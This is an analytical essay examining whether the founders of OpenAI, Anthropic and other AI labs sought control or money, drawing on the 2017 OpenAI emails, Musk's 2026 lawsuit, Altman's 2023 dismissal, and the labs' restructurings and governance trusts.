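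Of the five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, three therefore began as a response to another lab. Each needed money, researchers and ever larger models to stay at the frontier, and each gave the others a new rival to cite. Anyone who mainly fears that one company will control superintelligence should prefer several competitors, which Zuckerberg would count as part of a healthy balance of power, but people more worried about haste should prefer fewer.

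The first of these foundings, OpenAI's, may have rested on a misjudgement. *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), by the journalist Kevin Roose, examines what drives Amodei, Altman and Hassabis. According to VandeHei's summary in *How to think about the AI gods* (2026), Hassabis had imagined that scientists and world leaders would govern the lab that developed AI, and that the public would see the technology only after the big problems had been solved. VandeHei describes him as having to sprint "in a race he didn't want". If that is accurate, OpenAI's founders set out to beat a man who did not want to race, and helped to make him race. However, they could not have been sure of his intentions, and Google's executives might eventually have pushed for products anyway.

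The splits are weak evidence of sincerity. People who really feared a careless lab might well have left to start a safer one, and Anthropic could say that safety research needed a lab with frontier models. But Musk and Amodei each ended up running the lab that was supposed to correct the last one's faults, which an ambitious man tired of sharing control or working under someone else would also have wanted. Both men could instead have joined an existing competitor or pressed governments for regulation.

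### Did they believe it before it paid?

Some of the builders wrote about these dangers before they had a lab to promote. Shane Legg wrote in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei and Chris Olah, another future founder of Anthropic, led the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while working at Google.

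These writings make it unlikely that the founders invented their fears to impress investors. They are weaker evidence about whether the founders wanted power. Legg and Altman both expected the technology to be enormously powerful, and that prospect might frighten a person, attract them, or do both.

Some evidence also suggests a wider concern for other people. Amodei mentions in *Machines of Loving Grace* that he was an early donor to GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had paid a team from the start to study what happens inside AI models, even though the work had no commercial value for about four years. Both claims come from Amodei, but Anthropic published the research.

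Roose's account is more independent, although VandeHei is condensing it from the book, interviews and podcasts. In his summary, Amodei thinks he is building the equivalent of the atomic bomb and has to finish before someone reckless does. Amodei used to give every new employee a history of the bomb, and his hero is Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard urged the United States to build the bomb for fear that Nazi Germany would do so first, and then fought to restrain its use. VandeHei is less sure about Altman. Many former colleagues complain that Altman tells different people different things, and VandeHei calls his purpose "the mystery". This account gives fairly good reason to think Amodei and Hassabis are sincere, but leaves the question open for Altman.

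Szilard is an uncomfortable hero for someone in Amodei's position. Germany surrendered before the Americans had tested a bomb, but the project continued, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan despite Szilard's efforts to prevent it. He was sincere and on the winning side, but by then other people were making the decisions.

A private document from Anthropic also suggests a sincere but perhaps unsettling belief. Mills reports that a slide several years old, revealed in litigation, described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She adds that some staff think humanity should eventually hand authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it. If anyone at Anthropic meant the slide seriously, they probably did not want to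 rule themselves, though they would still be choosing a ruler for everyone else.

### An argument that anyone can use

Tegmark has noticed that people in AI safety who call superintelligence inevitable tend to conclude that their own group should build it. The third premise is the problem, because each lab judges its own character. If the heads of five labs each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least four of them are wrong, yet the argument gives all five a reason to race. A would-be dictator who thought himself benevolent could use the same argument. Outsiders may also judge a builder differently from how he judges himself. Axios reported that during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Judge Gonzalez Rogers suspected that a number of people "do not want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands".

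Even a founder who starts with good judgement may not keep it. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on *Core views*, Matuschak objects that the company never discusses incentives in that document. He writes that founders, funders and employees will all face strong pressure to accelerate, so a claim that they will resist it needs a proper justification.

One answer the builders give is that they have accepted limits. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the Charter's promise to help a rival and a cap on shareholders' returns are meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Amodei cites Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. He says other companies adopted their own policies within months, so a careful lab can improve its rivals' behaviour too. Zuckerberg says Meta's independent directors will approve the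 safety criteria for releasing models, because he doesn't think he or anyone else should decide alone.

A limit is the right kind of answer because outsiders can check it more easily than someone's character. But it only helps if the lab can't remove it when it becomes inconvenient. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI has dropped one of the two safeguards it had offered as reassurance, a commitment to step aside for a safer competitor.

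Altman and Zuckerberg also say that they will share the technology. Euronews quotes Altman as saying that the solution to the "ring of power" is "for no one to have the ring", and Zuckerberg would give superintelligence to billions of people. That would spread many of the benefits and make it harder for one company to keep the strongest tools for itself, but it would not give users control of the technology. A person could decide what to ask a Meta agent, while Meta would still decide how to train the underlying model and when to replace it. In *Our principles*, Altman goes further and says that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, but he names no body that could overrule OpenAI.

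## Did the founders want control for themselves?

In 2017 OpenAI's founders spent weeks bargaining over who would control a company that they thought might build AGI. Many of their emails and notes are now public. The negotiators were Altman, Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Musk, who supplied most of the money. Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with the lab, carried messages between them.

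Both sides in Musk's later lawsuit chose which evidence the public saw first. OpenAI (2024) published most of the emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, as part of its defence. In a later post, OpenAI accuses Musk of cherry-picking and gives at least one good example. Musk's court filing quoted him as saying on a call that he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic, but in the notes of the call he goes on to say "and is B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning some kind of for-profit company. But OpenAI's own posts have blacked-out lines and only paraphrase some of Musk's most damaging remarks.

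### Majority equity and "initial control"

The bargaining began because research was getting expensive. Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that AGI might need up to $10 billion in hardware, and that with enough funding OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Donors were unlikely to give that much. Musk had never been attached to the idea of OpenAI as a pure charity. In November 2015, before the launch, he had suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it. In July 2017 he told Brockman that the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. A week later he forwarded an article about China's AI plans as "another reason to change course". In August an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk said it was time for the next step.

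The four agreed on a for-profit company and then fell out over who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive. Zilis reported on 4 September that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50% to 60% of the shares. According to OpenAI, he said on a call that he didn't care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. If that is accurate, Musk wanted the money for a mission other than OpenAI's, and as majority owner he would have had a strong reason to run the lab for profit.

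Musk set out his plan for the board in an email of 13 September. He would appoint four directors, and the ordinary shareholders would elect three, who would in practice be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he promised that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members, or to 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". His appointees would have 57% of the votes at first, 33% on a board of 12 and 25% on a board of 16. Musk called 25% his "min comfort level". He wrote that if everyone else the founders had invited onto the board opposed them, "we should probably lose".

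If Musk had been set on permanent dictatorship, he would hardly have written that last line. But a rule in the same email made the promise much weaker. Nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, that meant six votes, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven and preserved his majority. Removing a director took the same near-unanimity, so his appointees could have protected one another even on a board of 16. Musk's control would have shrunk only if he let it. He may not have noticed this, since he wrote the email after midnight and said he was "super tired". The lawyers might also have changed the rule. Two days later his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, or b-corp, to house the new OpenAI.

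### The "Honest Thoughts" email

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had nearly accepted Musk's terms, but then realised they had been careless about what control of AGI would mean for the world.

They complained to Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want that, but they no longer took his word for it because of how he had negotiated. For example, he had said he hated being a chief executive, but also that he had to be one so that everyone would know he was in charge. Musk thought that their freedom to leave protected them. They answered that once the company was close to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual, so threatening to resign would lose its force. They reminded him that he feared Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship",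 said they feared it too, and concluded that it made no sense to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

That argument doesn't depend on Musk having bad motives. Even if he was sincere in September 2017, he might have changed his mind when AGI was near, and by then nobody could have stopped him.

Brockman and Sutskever questioned Altman's motives. They wrote that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement. They didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they said his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. They had worked with him for almost two years and still couldn't tell what he wanted, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about inferring his motives from his blog.

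The email's senders also gave Altman credit, admitting that they had been ready to ignore who would control AGI in the long run, "while Sam stood his ground". He may have done this on principle, but he also had a personal interest in resisting Musk, because both men wanted to be chief executive, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes.

Brockman and Sutskever then admitted that they had let the idea of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, which was why they hadn't pressed Musk on control. They had thought that their shares were good enough, "so why worry?" This is unusually good evidence, because the admission weakened their position with the two men they were bargaining against. It also distinguishes greed from the desire for power, since the prospect of money had made them more willing to let somebody else have the power.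 They even offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if Musk would keep working with them. But they made the offer while rejecting his terms, and he never accepted it, so they never had to give up anything.

Musk answered within ten minutes that he had had enough. He said they could either start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was giving them free money for a startup. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

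Musk might have reacted this way because he had just lost his bid for control, or because he suspected that the people he was donating to planned to get rich. The change in his position is better evidence of his motives. He was willing to turn the lab into a company while he expected to control it, but went back to insisting on a charity once the others refused him control.

### Reading Brockman's journal both ways

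Brockman wrote "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" during these same weeks. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, dates the question to September 2017, while Local News Matters dates it to August. Just before it, Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", so he was thinking about both independence and money.

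Brockman could realistically have become a billionaire. He and Sutskever proposed at the time that Musk hold a bare majority and that they hold 11% each. An 11% stake is worth $1 billion once a company is worth about $9 billion, less than many technology companies were worth even then. In his deposition, Brockman called becoming a billionaire a secondary motivation and said that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). He also conceded that he had never given the lab the $100,000 he had mentioned in an email asking others to donate.

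The entry for 6 November 2017 is harder to classify. Brockman and Sutskever had concluded that they "truly want the b-corp", and Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him [Musk] out". He noted that they had a "great position of power" which could disappear very quickly. He looked forward to raising money to show Musk that they could "outperform him even at something he's great at". But he also wrote that it would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. He recorded that Sutskever felt they morally shouldn't throw Musk out and should try to make the nonprofit work.

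Musk's side argues that the journal entry shows a man who knew what was right and did something else. OpenAI did set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, without Musk. OpenAI argues that the man was talking himself out of deceiving someone. It says the founders never accepted Musk's terms, and that they kept him on the board and tried to raise donations before choosing another structure.

The evidence supports OpenAI's reading better for November 2017 than for what followed. The conversion that Brockman called morally bankrupt was one that cut Musk out. By 2019 Musk had left of his own accord, and OpenAI says he turned down shares in the new entity several times, so what happened was milder than what Brockman had condemned. Still, Brockman's objection didn't stop him from gaining a fortune from an organisation that began as a charity.

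In her January 2026 order sending the case to trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote that these entries "could be read to suggest" that Brockman intended to deceive (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). She only had to decide whether there was a real dispute for a jury to hear, not whether he had deceived anyone.

### Tesla and the "moral high ground"

After the talks collapsed, Musk proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, his car company. OpenAI says he offered an immediate budget of a billion dollars that would grow exponentially. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that the only remedies he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI or of AI work at Tesla.

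The proposed merger with Tesla came with far more money, and the response to such an offer can show whether someone is a reluctant builder or wants control. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever turned it down. Brockman had already ranked a nonprofit above Tesla in his journal. They clearly cared who was in charge, but they had respectable reasons. "Honest Thoughts" had pointed out that Tesla's duty to its shareholders didn't match OpenAI's mission, and they would have been working for Musk, whom they had accused of wanting absolute control.

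Musk also had a choice, since he could have kept funding a lab that other people ran. He wrote that he would become much more involved if things changed, and would otherwise drop "to near zero". He resigned in February. He may have thought the lab was hopeless whoever ran it. That December he put its chance of mattering compared with Google, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." He also asked OpenAI to say publicly that he had no financial interest in its for-profit arm. Like Altman's lack of shares, this is evidence against greed but not against a desire for control, since a minority stake would not have given Musk control.

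Brockman answered the January email the same day with a long plan that included a list headed "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety, give governments unbiased advice, and "be perceived as" a place that provides a public good to researchers. The words "tool" and "perceived" suggest that he was managing OpenAI's reputation. But he also wrote in the same list that OpenAI owed its duty to humanity, that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that the lab would not risk destroying the world in a close race.

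Brockman was trying to keep a donor, so he was less candid in the email than in his journal. He was also using the donor's own phrase. On the September call about the new company, Musk had said that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground", and had called this "absolutely vital". Both men understood that a reputation for virtue would help the lab. OpenAI's early charitable status is therefore weaker evidence of selflessness than it seems, because a nonprofit could attract donations and idealistic researchers that an ordinary startup could not. The founders could still have been sincere, since a sincere charity also has to care about its reputation.

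### What the trial added

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and he was the first witness when the trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that he told the jury humanity could stop AI from "killing us all" only by denying control of it to people who wanted to profit. He later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit. In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt implied that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge.

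Musk also said that he could have started OpenAI as a company but "deliberately chose" a charity for the public good (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). That claim is hard to accept as it stands, because in 2015 he suggested an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, out of the jury's hearing, that Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

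Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to award more than $130 billion in damages to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. Giving up the damages suggests that he wasn't suing for money. However, a win would also have crippled a competitor of his company xAI, and he may also have had a personal motive. Shortly before the trial, Brockman allegedly proposed that both sides drop their claims, and Musk allegedly replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The judge didn't let the jury hear about the exchange.

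Brockman testified that the mission had always been his first goal and that it was Musk who had sought sole control. He recalled Musk saying that people "needed to know he was in charge". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, focused instead on the journal. Local News Matters reports Brockman's explanation that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo pointed out that Brockman had received about $30 billion without investing any money of his own, and asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion. Brockman had not, and replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth as much as $200 billion and could do a great deal of good. That is a fair defence of the result, but it gives little evidence of his motives, because the same restructuring enriched both the charity and him.

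Altman told the jury that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that he also said Musk had wanted his own children to inherit control. OpenAI had said in a January post that Musk once surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. Altman's testimony is slightly stronger evidence than the post because he gave it under oath, but he was a defendant describing his opponent. If the story is true, it is telling evidence of Musk's motives, because someone who wants control only because he trusts his own judgement has no obvious reason to leave it to his heirs.

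Molo used testimony from several of Altman's former colleagues, including Sutskever, to portray him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," Altman said. The cross-examination also covered OpenAI's business with companies in which Altman has a stake, including the payments firm Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. A chief executive with no shares in his company can still profit if it buys from companies he partly owns. That weakens the argument that Altman's lack of OpenAI shares shows he wasn't motivated by money.

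On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year time limit. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The court therefore didn't rule on whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust or unjustly enriched themselves, which were both questions before it (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). He also said that nobody who had followed the case closely could doubt that the two men had stolen a charity, though the jury had made no such finding.

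Another trial is due in March 2027, but it won't resolve whether the founders wanted control for themselves. In it, two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the market for chatbots, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). Apple has already settled.

### The board that dismissed Altman

Altman's attitude to control faced a harder test in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed him. He had told an interviewer that June that the board's power to do this was important, because nobody should have to trust one person with such a technology. The board said that he had not been consistently candid with it. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025) notes that the directors had reviewed a memo by Sutskever about Brockman before deciding.

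Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Within a week Altman was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had lost their seats. Brockman and Sutskever had warned in 2017 that a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual in it, but in 2023 Altman turned out to matter more to the company than its board did.

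The episode proves that the check on Altman was weak, but it is weaker evidence of what he wanted. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the research would have continued inside an ordinary corporation with no charity controlling it, and Altman could have returned to prevent that because he sincerely believed in OpenAI's structure. The employees also had mixed motives, since the crisis had put in doubt a planned share sale that was expected to make many of them rich.

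What happened to the directors is harder to explain innocently. Someone who really valued a board's power to fire him might have returned under the same board, or insisted on a new one with stronger protection from the staff and investors. In Altman's favour, the old directors had lost the confidence of almost all the staff, and he didn't get his own board seat back until March 2024. By then a law firm's review had concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that his conduct hadn't required it to remove him.

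Reuters reported that during the same crisis the board asked Amodei to replace Altman and raised the idea of merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he declined the job. His refusal to run the bigger lab is only mild evidence that he didn't want power above everything, because he would have inherited a staff in revolt and already had a lab of his own.

### Musk's quarter of Tesla

In January 2024 Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes. Otherwise, he said, he would prefer to build such products elsewhere. He held about 13% at the time, having sold many shares to pay for Twitter. In 2017, at a different company, he had also called 25% his "min comfort level".

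Musk said he wanted enough votes at Tesla to be influential but not so many that nobody could overturn him. With a quarter of the votes he could still lose, so he was not asking to be Tesla's dictator. But he was already its chief executive, and he was telling shareholders that he might take valuable work elsewhere unless they gave him more power. He could have taken it to xAI, which he had launched the year before.

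Musk has said that AI and robots could bring abundance to everyone, but he also asked for more votes for himself at Tesla. In October 2025 he told investors that he wouldn't be comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had a strong influence over it. The next month Tesla's shareholders approved a stock award that could raise his share of the votes to about 25% if the company meets a series of targets. If he had cared only about abundance, he would have built the AI and robots at Tesla whatever his share of the votes. If he was worried about who might one day command the robots, he could have asked for safeguards that applied to every owner, such as independent trustees with a veto.

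### How far the record goes

The case that Musk wanted control is strong, partly because much of the evidence is in his own words and he made similar demands more than six years apart. His fear of other people's AI also looks real. In February 2016, long before any lawsuit, he wrote privately to Sutskever that DeepMind's chance of success rose every year. He probably had both motives, with the fear giving him a reason to want control. No document settles whether he would have wanted it without the fear, though the remark about his children, if he made it, suggests he would.

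There is better evidence that Brockman was tempted by money than by power. He enjoyed having a strong position and wanted to beat Musk at fundraising, but he was prepared to let Musk hold a majority of the company, which someone chiefly after power would have resisted from the start. The moral scruples he recorded in his journal were probably genuine too, since he had nobody to impress there.

Altman is the hardest of the three to judge because he put so little in writing. His published emails are mostly short and practical, and much of the evidence about him is colleagues' opinions of him. He opposed Musk's control in 2017 and regained his own position in 2023, either of which he could have done because he wanted to run OpenAI himself or because he thought the alternatives were worse. There is plenty of testimony against him, but most of it concerns whether he tells the truth, which doesn't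 settle his motive because a person could lie to advance either a mission or his own ambition.

It is hard to generalize from this evidence to the rest of the industry. The public can read these emails because the founders fought over control and one of them could afford to sue. Founders who share power amicably rarely end up in court, so private papers released through lawsuits will make power struggles look more common than they are. The papers are also old. OpenAI had 55 employees in July 2017, and by the trial it was worth $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified as an expert for Musk, told the jury that the fortune to be made by building AGI first makes each company feel "that it needs to be in this race". Under cross-examination, he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was trying to build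 AGI.

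## What have investors and ownership done to the founding missions?

The fortunes that Russell described have grown along with the cost of staying in the race. In 2017 Sutskever guessed that AGI might need up to $10 billion of hardware. In October 2026 Fortune reported that Meta planned up to $145 billion of capital spending for that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, up to $205 billion. Some of this money pays for ordinary cloud and advertising services, but at that rate Meta would spend $10 billion in less than a month.

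### How cost changes a purpose

A lab can drift from its mission without anyone deciding to abandon it. Suppose a charity wants to build AGI carefully and believes it can influence the outcome only as one of the leading labs. Each generation of models costs much more than the last, and eventually donations can't cover it. OpenAI has put its total donations at about $130 million. The charity therefore sells investors a claim on future profits, and gives its staff similar claims because rivals do. Those claims are worth something only if the lab earns revenue, so it launches products. The products need more computing power, and the lab goes back to investors for a larger sum. Each funding round adds people who will lose money if the lab slows down, and the lab will need their goodwill in the next round.

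Investors can also set conditions. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, announced in March 2025 that a planned OpenAI funding round of up to $40 billion could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. An offer like that could lead OpenAI to change its legal form even if nobody there had become greedier.

Contracts for computing power add to the pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines the company's share filing and finds that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, but had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Its cash would cover about a sixth of that, and it must earn or raise the rest. If its founders decided to slow down, the company would still owe the money unless its contracts let it cancel.

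This pressure affects sincere idealists and power-seekers alike, so a lab's commercial drift is weak evidence of its founders' motives. The protections the founders set up against it, and what they did when those protections constrained them, are better evidence.

### OpenAI's three structures

OpenAI has changed its legal form twice.

| | Nonprofit (2015) | Capped profit (2019) | Public benefit corporation (2025) |
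|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the board | The nonprofit's directors choose their own successors | The nonprofit's board also governs the new company | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors |
| Limit on investors' returns | No investors | 100 times their money for the first investors, with lower caps planned for later ones | None |
| Nonprofit's financial share | Everything | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | 26%, plus a right to more shares later |
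| What regulators required | Ordinary charity law | Ordinary charity law | 20 conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware |

Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, an investor who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI built something like AGI, which its founders said they were preparing for. OpenAI also gave the nonprofit governance of any AGI and excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to the technology, so the nonprofit could have declined to sell it.

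In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give up most of this. The company would run itself, and a separate nonprofit would spend money on health care, education and science. The *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, points out that the nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder. The two attorneys general objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge.

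The attorneys general of Delaware and California then negotiated the terms of OpenAI's recapitalization. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and would not oppose the plan in court.

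These protections are substantial, but OpenAI's leaders deserve only limited credit for accepting them under pressure from officials who could have sued. The December 2024 plan is a better guide to what the leaders would have chosen freely, though even it may reflect investors' wishes more than Altman's.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the foundation's control of the business "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on it. That goes a little too far, because the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, although the dismissal lasted less than a week.

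A more practical worry is that the foundation's board and the company board it oversees have nearly the same members. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight foundation directors, including Altman, and all but Kolter were to serve on the company's board as well. A second director was due to leave the company's board within a year. Directors who serve on both boards must therefore balance shareholders' interests against the mission and then judge whether they did so properly. *Not For Private Gain* doubts that even conscientious directors could do this consistently.

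Shareholders can also remove directors if holders of two-thirds of the shares agree, but no more than a third of the board in any year. For now, this is unlikely. If each share carries one vote and the foundation uses its 26% to defend a director, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote for removal. Removal will become easier if new share issues dilute the foundation's stake.

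### What the charity gave up

The foundation gave up its claim on profits above the caps in exchange for a much larger ordinary stake. Whether that was a good trade depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that investors and staff would have reached their caps once OpenAI had paid out a total of $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit would have received 2% of that first trillion and everything beyond it.

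| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share, old terms | Nonprofit's share, new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the extra shares |

On these assumptions, the charity does better under the new terms until OpenAI is worth about $1.3 trillion, and worse after that. OpenAI has never published the details of its caps, so outsiders can't calculate the real turning point. But the new terms clearly leave the charity better off if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, and worse off if it builds a technology that transforms the economy, which is the outcome the founders created the charity for.

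Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. OpenAI responds by pointing to the foundation's warrant, a right to receive additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this rewards the foundation for favouring speed over caution. The concern is reasonable but perhaps overstated. OpenAI says the size of the reward depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so a slow, safe climb would pay as well as a fast one to the same price. The warrant still gives the foundation a reason to fear losing the race.

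Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $167 billion in shares and rights to shares, more than any other American charity. It gave away about $41 million that year. Giving has since sped up. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in December 2026 that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million. That is still well under 1% of its assets. American law requires private foundations to distribute about 5% a year, though this foundation isn't in that category. It also has an excuse, because its wealth consists of shares in an unlisted company. Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially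 for a stock market listing in June 2026 but said it hadn't decided on the timing.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's founders had worked under OpenAI's structure and chose a different one. They made the company a public benefit corporation from the start and in 2023 announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) attributes this to the founders' "deep commitment" to social good, but the lawyers who wrote it had designed the trust for Anthropic, their client. The article is therefore better evidence that no regulator required the trust than it is of the founders' motives.

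Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes three groups with power over the board or shareholder votes:

- The trust holds a single share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.
- The seven co-founders jointly hold another single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
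- Public shareholders divide the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy.

At Anthropic, employees other than the founders get votes on a few specified matters. Amazon and Google, both large investors, hold stock that normally has no vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

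The trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz complains that this looks like a good corporate governance body but not an AI safety body. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they work mainly through the directors they choose.

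The trust is close to a veto held by outsiders, which would be strong evidence that the founders don't want to rule. However, Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders do need the employees' agreement, which is a real limit on them. But OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's employees, who own shares, might side with the founders against trustees who wanted to slow the company down.

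OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says the company has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. It has a good case on safety decisions, where OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, while Anthropic's must balance their mission against the interests of shareholders and other people the company affects. But Anthropic's overseers look more independent, since its trustees own no shares and don't run the business they are checking.

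### Giving away the money and keeping control

Each of Anthropic's co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg puts each holding at about 240 million shares. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. At $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, so a founder who keeps the pledge will give away about $16 billion and have about $4 billion left.

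That would be a very large gift, and it is evidence against greed as a founder's main motive. It is much weaker evidence about the pursuit of power, because the founders would lose only the votes attached to the shares they gave away. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, and a separate share they hold jointly would still carry 50.1% of the vote if they gave away nearly all of that stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that without special voting rights, their small stake would have left them with limited influence after the listing.

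Founders devoted to the mission might choose this arrangement because they expect ordinary investors to push for haste and want enough votes to resist. Giving away most of their wealth would also reduce their own temptation to hurry. But someone who wanted to rule might make the same choice. A person with $4 billion can already buy almost anything, so a deciding vote in a company that may build superintelligence could easily be worth more to him than another $16 billion.

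The terms of the founders' share both limit and preserve their power. No founder controls it alone, and if most of them can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. It also lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days. But it has no expiry date, so three founders could keep it going for decades. Their decision to keep the share themselves is more revealing than its terms, because they could have given it to the trust, which would have protected the company from impatient investors just as well. They may have doubted that four or five part-time trustees understood AI well enough to have so much power. That concern is fair, but it is also the "better us than them" argument applied to the people they had appointed to watch them.

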